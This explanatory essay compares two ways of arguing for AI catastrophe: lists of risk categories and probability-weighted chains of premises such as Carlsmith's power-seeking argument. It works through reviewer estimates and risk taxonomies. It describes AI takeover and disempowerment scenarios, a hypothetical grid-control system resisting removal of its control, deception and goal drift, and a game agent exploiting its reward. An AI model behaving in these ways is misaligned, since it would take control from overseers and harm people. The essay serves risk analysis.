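# Lists of Risk Categories and Chains of Premises as Arguments for AI Catastrophe

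## Two ways to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually take one of two forms. A *category list* names several sources of danger, such as AI-assisted terrorism or a race between developers, mostly without estimating how likely each one is. A *premise chain* sets out claims that must all be true for a particular kind of disaster to happen, assigns each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities into one estimate.

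People who take the subject seriously disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe three views in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the philosophical arguments: a vocal minority expects human extinction by default, other writers think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and some doubt that the risk is large enough even to justify precautions.

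Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use a category list in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorting the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and "rogue AIs". They say that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others, but they give no probabilities.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a chain of six premises to describe one way AI could cause a catastrophe. The premises run from the feasibility of powerful AI systems that make plans to a permanent loss of human power. He assigns each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

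### What the estimates are estimates of

In most of this literature, a *catastrophe* is harm on a global scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Bales and colleagues also count threats to human autonomy and potential, so an event could meet their definition without killing anyone.

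An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such endpoints. Everyone may die. Humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Or they may survive, possibly in comfort, with no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Carlsmith's argument is about this last endpoint. Extinction is mostly accepted as a catastrophe, but someone who expected AI systems to build a good future might not regard the loss of human control as one. Carlsmith therefore includes a separate premise that losing control would be an existential catastrophe.

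Two more terms describe what an AI system does rather than what happens to humanity. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers or users did not intend. It differs from ordinary failure, in which a system pursues the intended aim but does so badly. In Carlsmith's example, a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system is not misaligned, because it was trying to make money as they wanted.

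*Power-seeking* is an AI system's effort to gain or keep control over people, resources or its surroundings in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. This behavior is misaligned and could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's whole future. The case would be more worrying if the system hacked into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or resisted attempts to remove its control of the grid.

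These definitions matter because two people can give very different numbers for "AI risk" without disagreeing about what is likely to happen. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, there would be an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

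A high death toll and an existential catastrophe are also different in kind, since either can occur without the other. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would pass the institute's threshold, though the survivors might well recover. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would be existential but would not pass the threshold.

Estimates also differ in the dates and causes they cover. Carlsmith's covers only the years up to 2070 and excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems ruin the future without seeking power. Hendrycks and colleagues include deliberate misuse. If someone did estimate a total probability for their list by 2070, it should be higher than Carlsmith's even if everyone agreed on the facts. A commenter on the post *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who keeps a database of such estimates, warned that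 most of them are not directly comparable because people define the outcome differently and attach different caveats.

### Conditional probability and two rules

Both forms of argument use *conditional probability*, which is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, and a football club has a 50% chance of cancelling its match if it rains and a 5% chance if it stays dry. Then P(cancellation | rain) is 50%. The overall probability of cancellation is 23%, which is the 20% chance that it rains and the club cancels plus the 3% chance that it stays dry and the club cancels.

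The *product rule* gives the chance that two things both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The chance of both rain and a cancellation is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. Adding a third step means multiplying by its probability, assuming the first two have happened. If the club has an 80% chance of refunding tickets after a cancellation for rain, the chance of rain, a cancellation and a refund is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%. Each extra step either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

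It is easy to forget the condition. Multiplying the 40% chance of rain by the overall 23% chance of a cancellation would give about 9%, less than half the right answer, because cancellations are more likely when it rains.

A different rule covers the case where one event out of several is enough. Say a commuter will miss a morning meeting if her alarm clock fails, if her train does not run, or if something blocks the road to the station, and that each of these has a 10% chance. Suppose also that they are *independent*, meaning that news of one would not change the odds of the others. She arrives on time only if all three go right, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The chance that at least one goes wrong is whatever remains, 0.271 or about 27%. For independent events in general:

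P(at least one of A, B, C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

Adding the three risks would give 30%. That is slightly too much, since the sum counts a morning with two mishaps twice.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer can depend heavily on it. If winter storms caused all three mishaps, so that they always happened on the same mornings, the chance of missing the meeting would be 10%. If no two ever happened on the same morning, it would be 30%. Three risks of 10% each can therefore add up to anything between 10% and 30%, and we can't tell where in that range the total falls from the separate figures alone. When the events depend on one another, we can still use the product rule by multiplying the chance that the alarm rings by the chance that the train runs given that the alarm rang, and so on. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance of missing the meeting.

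### The layout of an argument and the structure of an event

An event is *conjunctive* if it requires all of several conditions to hold, and *disjunctive* if it requires at least one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a conjunctive disaster is at most as probable as its least likely condition, while a disjunctive disaster is at least as probable as its most likely one. These limits are useful for checking probability estimates. The page uses Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model. Its disjunctive example is a 2022 argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that any of several conditions could bring about catastrophe.

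"List" and "chain" describe how an author sets out an argument. They are not synonyms for "disjunctive" and "conjunctive", which describe how the event itself comes about. Real disasters usually mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures. The forum page gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold, or if a third one does.

For example, suppose a house can catch fire either from a gas leak and a spark or from a faulty heater alone. Over some period, the leak has a 10% chance, the spark has a 50% chance given a leak, and the heater has a 3% chance of starting a fire, independently of the gas. The chance of a gas fire is then 5%, and the chance of a fire by either route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or just under 8%. The house is as likely to burn whether a safety inspector lists its hazards or writes a chain of premises about gas, but the chain's 5% is too low as an estimate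 for all fires. Carlsmith similarly concedes that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound even for catastrophes that come from power-seeking, since some of those could happen without all six premises being true.

A list of risk categories can include probabilities. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and a catch-all "other". Of the 135 people they approached, 75 replied. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". Answers varied widely, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. These probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe happening. A researcher who gave one scenario 12%, and thought an existential catastrophe from AI had a 10% chance of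 happening, would multiply the two to get an overall probability of 1.2% for that scenario.

A chain can also be one item in a list. Under the heading of rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues set out three premises about power-seeking that resemble some of Carlsmith's, though without numbers. Chin maps the steps from initial hazard to final harm for each of six catastrophic risks. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise give different sequences for different endpoints. An acute disaster has to spread, continue despite attempts to intervene, and then prevent recovery, whereas gradual disempowerment may involve no acute disaster, only a slow transfer of authority that people eventually cannot reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against multiplying a single set of factors to cover every pathway.

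A chain of premises can also contain a list. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) responds to critics who said that arguments for AI risk depend on a linear series of events that must all occur. It takes one event in the usual series, AI gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, and describes four ways it could happen. Hardware might run ahead of software, so that a new algorithm could immediately run on many cheap machines. Machines might design ever faster machines, or ever more intelligent ones. Power might also pass to AI slowly, as people automate more of the economy. Any one of these could be enough, and Sotala notes that they can also reinforce one another. An event that can happen in several ways may be quite probable even if each way is fairly unlikely.

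*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one can write any event as a string of "ands" or a string of "ors". Even a string of ten "ands" can be likely: if each condition has a conditional probability of 99%, all ten hold about 90% of the time. According to the post, Soares reaches his disjunctive picture by starting from success. Because many things have to go right for AI to go well, the failure of any one of them is a way for it to go badly. Likewise, one can describe the commuter's morning conjunctively, as the things that must go right to arrive on time, or disjunctively, as the ways to miss the meeting, without changing the odds.

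In another example from the same post, the structure does change the number. The author breaks the risk from the first project to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability in all areas) into four conditions and multiplies their probabilities to get 5.25%. But many projects will follow, and a disaster in any of them would be enough, so the author puts the overall risk at around 25%. Five or six independent projects of equal risk would reach that figure. The author expects a very large number of projects, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and later projects to be safer. The 25% is a rough judgement about how those considerations balance.

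### What a comparison has to settle

If the layout of an argument doesn't change the odds of the event, lists and chains differ in how they affect people's reasoning. Chains may make people's estimates too low. Carlsmith suggests that people may fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that they may be reluctant to put any single premise close to 100%. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide conditions instead of removing them. Lists may make estimates too high, because a careless total can count the same catastrophe more than once. For example, a catastrophe that begins with a race between developers and ends with a terrorist obtaining a stolen system belongs under several headings. We can't tell from logic alone how large either error is in practice, or whether careful people can avoid it.

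The philosopher Leonard Dung describes the traditional method as asking what one must assume to conclude that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and then judging how probable those assumptions are. Cappelen and colleagues have proposed starting instead from the assumptions under which humanity survives. The probabilities from the two methods should add up to 100%, but it is an open question whether they do when people use them.

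Lists and chains can also be compared by how useful they are. A government or foundation with limited money has to decide which dangers to work on, and it may choose differently depending on whether it relies on a list or a chain. New evidence also keeps arriving from experiments on AI systems and from accidents. Someone who holds either kind of argument needs to be able to tell which part of it a new result affects and how far the conclusion should move.

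## What a chain of premises claims

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls *APS systems*, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. All six premises concern the years up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

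1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith relied on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them. He expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for many jobs that people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% was the chance that many jobs don't really need this combination, for example because collections of specialised systems could do them instead.
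3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. Developers pick systems that score well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. On the other hand, Carlsmith thought that training might remove much of the tendency to seek power, and that testing, regulation and legal liability would put people off using doubtful systems.
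4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. If dangerous systems are easier to build and still tempting, he expected the less responsible developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. He also expected smaller incidents to come first, which might prompt people to fix the problem in time.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing everything, but Carlsmith thought that a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble.
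6. Catastrophe, 95%. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith said he had not thought about this premise very much.

Multiplying the six gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The partial products are forecasts too. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 21% chance that the premises hold as far as alignment difficulty, a 14% chance as far as a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5.4% chance as far as disempowerment.

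These figures are from 2021, and anyone using the chain today would want to replace several of them, starting with timelines. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in a May 2022 note but gave no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it which estimates he had revised. Carlsmith (2023) repeated "greater than 10%" in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which announced a condensed edition for the book *Essays on Longtermism*. When he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than he thought people there typically were.

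### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Small changes to the six credences compound when they are multiplied. Cutting each by a tenth of its value, so that 65% becomes 58.5%, nearly halves the total.

He got a somewhat narrower range when he drew the probabilities at random from distributions, because six separate draws rarely all come out high or all come out low. But he warned that this method misses some correlations. Someone who underestimates how hard alignment is may underestimate the chance of disempowerment for the same reason, in which case the errors add up instead of cancelling.

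He also tried to adjust his numbers, though only roughly, for two broader doubts. The whole argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk mostly worried about it already.

As a further check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use (35%), and misaligned systems then disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5%. This is weak support for the original figure, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also reworded the premises as claims that things will go well,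 in case gloomy wording had influenced him. However, each new figure is 100% minus the old one, so this version could not have exposed an error.

As Carlsmith warned, merging premises further or forecasting the catastrophe in one step could hide some of the conditions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) condenses the argument into four parts. The first part, that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk in the not-too-distant future, itself contains four conditions: the systems have to arrive in that period, perform many important tasks at or above human level, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and be aware that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

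A short premise can also cover several alternatives without stating them, any one of which would make it true. For example, Hadshar considers two ways a system could end up with misaligned goals. It might learn the goal its designers specified, when that goal isn't quite what they meant. Or it might learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. Someone who estimates the probability of a short premise by intuition could therefore overestimate it by overlooking conditions that must all hold, or underestimate it by overlooking some of the ways it could be true.

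### Why the product is a lower bound

The 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, and power-seeking AI could cause others. The gap is easier to see with two premises. Call them A and B, call the catastrophe C, and suppose that C is certain if A and B are both true. The *law of total probability* lets us split the possibilities into cases that don't overlap and add up the chance of C in each:

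P(C) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) × P(C | A and not B) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only P(A and B), which is P(A) × P(B | A). The other two terms cover catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. Neither can be negative, so the product is at most P(C).

Carlsmith's two versions of the argument make it possible to put a number on a missing term, though for alignment difficulty instead of catastrophe. In the six-premise version, there is an 80% chance of strong incentives and then a 40% chance that alignment is much harder, which makes 32%. In the three-premise version he didn't assume strong incentives, and he gave alignment difficulty 35%. The extra three percentage points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, which implies that he gave alignment difficulty about a 15% chance in those cases:

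0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35

The lower figure fits his explanation that a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to use without strong incentives. The six-premise product leaves out cases without those incentives, along with any catastrophes they lead to.

Carlsmith gives other examples of what the product misses. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, or put misaligned systems into use by accident, without finding them attractive. Systems that don't qualify as APS might seek power anyway. To cover such cases, he says he would probably raise his total by "a percentage point or two".

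Those examples are all still catastrophes from power-seeking. Misuse and other kinds of misalignment, which Carlsmith set aside from the start, would need further terms. Hadshar treats misaligned power-seeking as one class of loss-of-control risk and misuse as a separate pathway, and adds that some scholars see a third pathway in the interactions between many AI systems. The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the probability of the six-premise scenario at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35% to 40%.

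The true probability that all six premises hold is a lower bound on the risk, but Carlsmith's 5% is only an estimate of that probability, the product of his guesses for each premise. If he was too pessimistic about disempowerment, the risk could be well under 5%.

Readers can also infer too much safety from the 5% estimate. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the report, noted that 5% means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was far too confident. The 95% covers only the scenario in the six premises, so it doesn't rule out other disasters. In another comment on the post, a reader recommended also discussing more general risk estimates to avoid giving a false sense of security.

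### Where people disagree

Public figures usually give a single estimate for AI risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said any such estimate is a wild guess. We can't tell from these similar figures whether the three men expect similar things to happen.

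A chain lets people compare their answers one premise at a time. Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith (2021) published their reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which had grown to twelve public reviews by 2023. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5%.

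Two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both arrived at a total of 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace put timelines at 10% and high-impact failures at 95%. The engineer put timelines at 90% and high-impact failures at 10%, out of optimism that people would learn from early warnings. If it became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and nothing else changed, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would barely change.

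Comparing estimates premise by premise can also show why two people's totals differ. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, arrived at 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but lower ones for timelines (25%), disempowerment (20%) and catastrophe (50%). He expected APS systems to arrive later and thought people could correct failures fairly easily in most scenarios. He also thought uncorrected systems would probably have only subtly misaligned values, which might even be better than human ones.

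The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of ten of the twelve reviewers and those of a later group of *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It leaves out an anonymous academic, whose answers were partly ambiguous, and Nate Soares, who didn't use all six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters, median, 2023 |
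|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

The reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The lowest figure for each came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that AI systems would tend to seek power and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Even without the lowest answer to each premise, these two have the widest ranges in relative terms, at 15% to 80% and 20% to 95%. Relative differences matter because the probabilities are multiplied together. Raising one premise from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the total by ten, while raising it from 90% to 99%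 increases the total by only a tenth.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He gave the highest overall estimate, more than 77%, and was among the reviewers who worried that splitting the argument into many stages pushes estimates down. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3% overall, which he later revised to about 4%. He attributed the small remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

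Carlsmith (2023) reported the superforecasters' answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage, not far from his 14%. The big difference comes afterwards. They thought disempowerment would follow in one case out of twenty, where he had said two out of five. (Their medians multiply to about 0.2% overall, but they gave 1% when asked for the total. Medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median for the whole.)

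The superforecasters also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to them on this premise because he saw it as largely an ethical question, where a good forecasting record matters less. Overall, he moved only somewhat towards their view. The 2070 deadline partly explains their low total. In a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, supposing that such AI exists by 2070.

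All these comparisons assume that people mean the same thing by each premise. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on misaligned AI, but he was still unsure what counted as permanent disempowerment. He asked whether the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds take over most activity, would count, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the copies counted as human and, if not, on how intentional the change had been. Some of the differences in the table may therefore arise because reviewers pictured different outcomes.

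### How a chain differs from a proof

In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A critic who shows that one premise is false has shown that the argument fails to prove its conclusion. Doubt about the weakest premise in a chain may not justify dismissing the argument in the same way.

Carlsmith was estimating the chance that AI will disempower humanity, not trying to prove that it will. His estimate of about 5% already includes his doubts about the premises, two of which, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, he thought were more likely false than true. Someone with stronger doubts can use lower numbers. Cutting alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, for example, lowers the total to about 1.3%. A reader can also think each of the six premises is more likely true than false and still find the conclusion unlikely. If each gets 60%, the total is just under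 5%.

In *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, the research group AI Impacts likewise calls whether a similar argument about superhuman AI succeeds "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith*, a 2023 forum post, recommends reading the shorter version of his report as an explanation of a worldview or as a rough quantitative model. Read that way, it may be useful even to people who would use very different probabilities.

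If one premise were proved false, the product of the premises' probabilities would be zero, but catastrophes that don't need that premise would still be possible. Carlsmith said he would nonetheless feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century. A critic who wants to show that the risk is negligible has to argue that the product is tiny, as Thorstad did, and also that the probability of catastrophe by other routes is small.

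## What a list of risk categories claims

Carlsmith's chain leaves out misuse and several other routes to catastrophe, while a category list sets such routes side by side. Hendrycks and colleagues sort theirs by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, since somebody wants to do harm. An AI race has an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies and countries into taking risks that are in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental and come from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them. Rogue AIs have a cause internal to the technology, since people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than they are.

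| Category | Some of the hazards | Some of the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Engineered pandemics, AI agents released to do harm, mass propaganda, permanent dictatorship | Better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Autonomous weapons, automated retaliation, mass unemployment, dependence on AI | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
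| Organisational risks | Accidental leaks, theft of AI systems, suppression of safety concerns | Internal and external audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | Extreme pursuit of flawed objectives, goals that drift, power-seeking, deception | Keeping AI out of the riskiest uses, an international off-switch, research on control |

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" treats bioterrorism in the same way as most of its other risks. It begins with a precedent, the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The paper then describes how AI could add to the danger. About 30,000 people now have the skills and equipment to make new pathogens, and AI assistants could give many more people the skills. A fictional story follows, in which a start-up's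 AI model for biological engineering leaks onto the internet. An extremist group that has been failing for years uses the model to design a virus, which spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions. Finally, the paper suggests remedies and describes a world in which the problem has been solved.

The story about the AI race describes a war that nobody intends. Rival militaries let AI systems control retaliation because they fear human officers would be too slow. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

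Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability for any of the four categories, but they make some claims about likelihood. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is proportional to the number of people able to make one, so AI could raise that chance by orders of magnitude. They don't estimate what the chance is to begin with. They also assume that the people who gain the ability would be as likely to use it as those who have it now.

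They also call the existential risk from AI "too high" for rapid development to be prudent, and want to reduce it to a negligible level, such as under 0.001% per century. They must therefore think the risk is above 0.001%, but so do most people who have estimated it. Even the superforecasters, who were among the optimists, put it at 1% by 2070, which is a thousand times higher. So readers can't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues would say 1% or 50%.

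The list is also not a prediction that everything on it will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of the catastrophes are incompatible. For instance, humanity could not both die out this century and live under a permanent world dictatorship.

### Three kinds of list

The four categories are an *open enumeration*, meaning that they cover the main sources of danger Hendrycks and colleagues know about and leave room for others. In the section on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues say that their examples are only the ones they can foresee.

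A *decision tree* sorts every possible case by asking a series of questions. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built one for harms that AI causes to whole societies. They modelled it on the *fault trees* that safety engineers use, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes through "and" and "or" junctions. If the branches at every junction cover all the possibilities, so does the whole tree. Critch and Russell's questions are about who was accountable and what they intended:

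1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
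5. Were they acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and if not, criminal weaponisation.

Critch and Russell's example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. They illustrate a bigger-than-expected impact with an imagined social media company that accidentally leaks artificial hate speech it generated to test its filters.

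*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes a similar approach to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it for people who hear that AI might cause human extinction and ask "But how?" They sort scenarios into five categories by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. The categories can overlap, so they suggest putting each scenario in the first one that fits. For example, if a state and a terrorist group both set out to kill, the event counts under states. They tell one story for each category and present the stories as avoidable possibilities.

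The third kind of list is a catalogue of other people's lists. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In its current version, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*, it contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. One of its two classifications goes by type of hazard or harm, with seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The other goes by cause and has three parts:

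- *Entity*: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm.
- *Intent*: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing*: whether it happens before or after the system's deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues found enough detail to code 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

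These percentages are shares of the entries in a database, so they reflect how much people have written about each risk. A danger that appears in thirty frameworks gets more entries than one that appears in two, even if the second is far more likely. Slattery and colleagues say that the right balance between risks before and after deployment would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover.

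### Why a complete list can still miss things

Critch and Russell warn that an exhaustive taxonomy may be useless. For example, we could classify every AI harm by whether it happens on a prime-numbered day of the month without helping us understand any of them.

The answers to each question in a decision tree cover every case, so the tree is complete even if nobody can think of an example for some of its branches. Unintentional omnicide, for example, includes every way in which AI could kill everyone without anybody meaning it to. Critch and Tsimerman describe one such way, in which robots gain legal rights, come to dominate the economy and the electorate, and replace farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure until most people starve. If there are other ways, the category includes them too, but reading the paper would not help a government prepare for them.

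Completeness also depends on the definition at the top of the tree. Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every omnicide, but they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because it involves no killing.

Still, a well-chosen question can help people find scenarios they would otherwise overlook. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for presuming that a system's creators share one intention. They ask whether there is a unified group of creators, which leads them to consider harms that many separately built systems could cause together. Such risks are easy to miss. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks, which arise from interactions between AI systems, in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20.

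Combining lists fills some of these gaps. In December 2024, the database held just over 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks, in 23 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Updates*, 2024). It has since gained hundreds of risks but only one subdomain. This suggests that the subdomains cover nearly everything people have written about AI risk, at least at that level of detail. It is much weaker evidence that they cover every danger that could arise, since a catalogue of published lists can't include one that nobody has thought of.

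### The argument behind a list

Authors of lists often recommend doing something about the risks, which means that they are making an argument even if they don't set out its premises. It seems to go like this:

1. There are several credible ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody has ruled them out.
3. Therefore, the total risk is high enough to deserve action.

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this in their conclusion. They argue that uncertainty about when the risks might become catastrophic, together with the size of the stakes, makes a convincing case for starting work now.

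The first premise is easier to defend for some items than for others. Terrorists have already tried to kill large numbers of people, and AI systems have already exploited flaws in the objectives their designers gave them. In one boat-racing game, a system learned to circle three targets for points instead of finishing the race. These precedents make the causes credible, although the harm fell far short of a global catastrophe. Goal drift, in which an AI system's aims change over time, has less evidence behind it, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their section on it the most speculative.

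The fictional stories add little evidence, because each is a chain of events. For the bioterrorism story to come true, the model has to leak, the extremists have to obtain it, and their virus has to work and then spread undetected for months. That exact sequence is very unlikely, but the category also includes every other way of using AI to start a pandemic, so it can be much more likely than the story.

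The second premise is a very weak claim, because something that nobody has ruled out may still have a tiny probability. For example, nobody can rule out that a particular lottery ticket will win.

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about four in a million. If each has a 20% chance, the total is 59%:

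1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.59

Both cases fit the description "several routes, none ruled out", and so does almost any probability in between. Counting the routes doesn't help us estimate the probability either, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them. The MIT repository has seven domains, 24 subdomains and 1,725 entries, and choosing which of these to count doesn't change how dangerous the world is.

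Critch and Tsimerman say that human survival logically requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide they list. This is true if "preventing" only means that none of them happens, but it doesn't show that any of them would happen if people made no effort to stop it.

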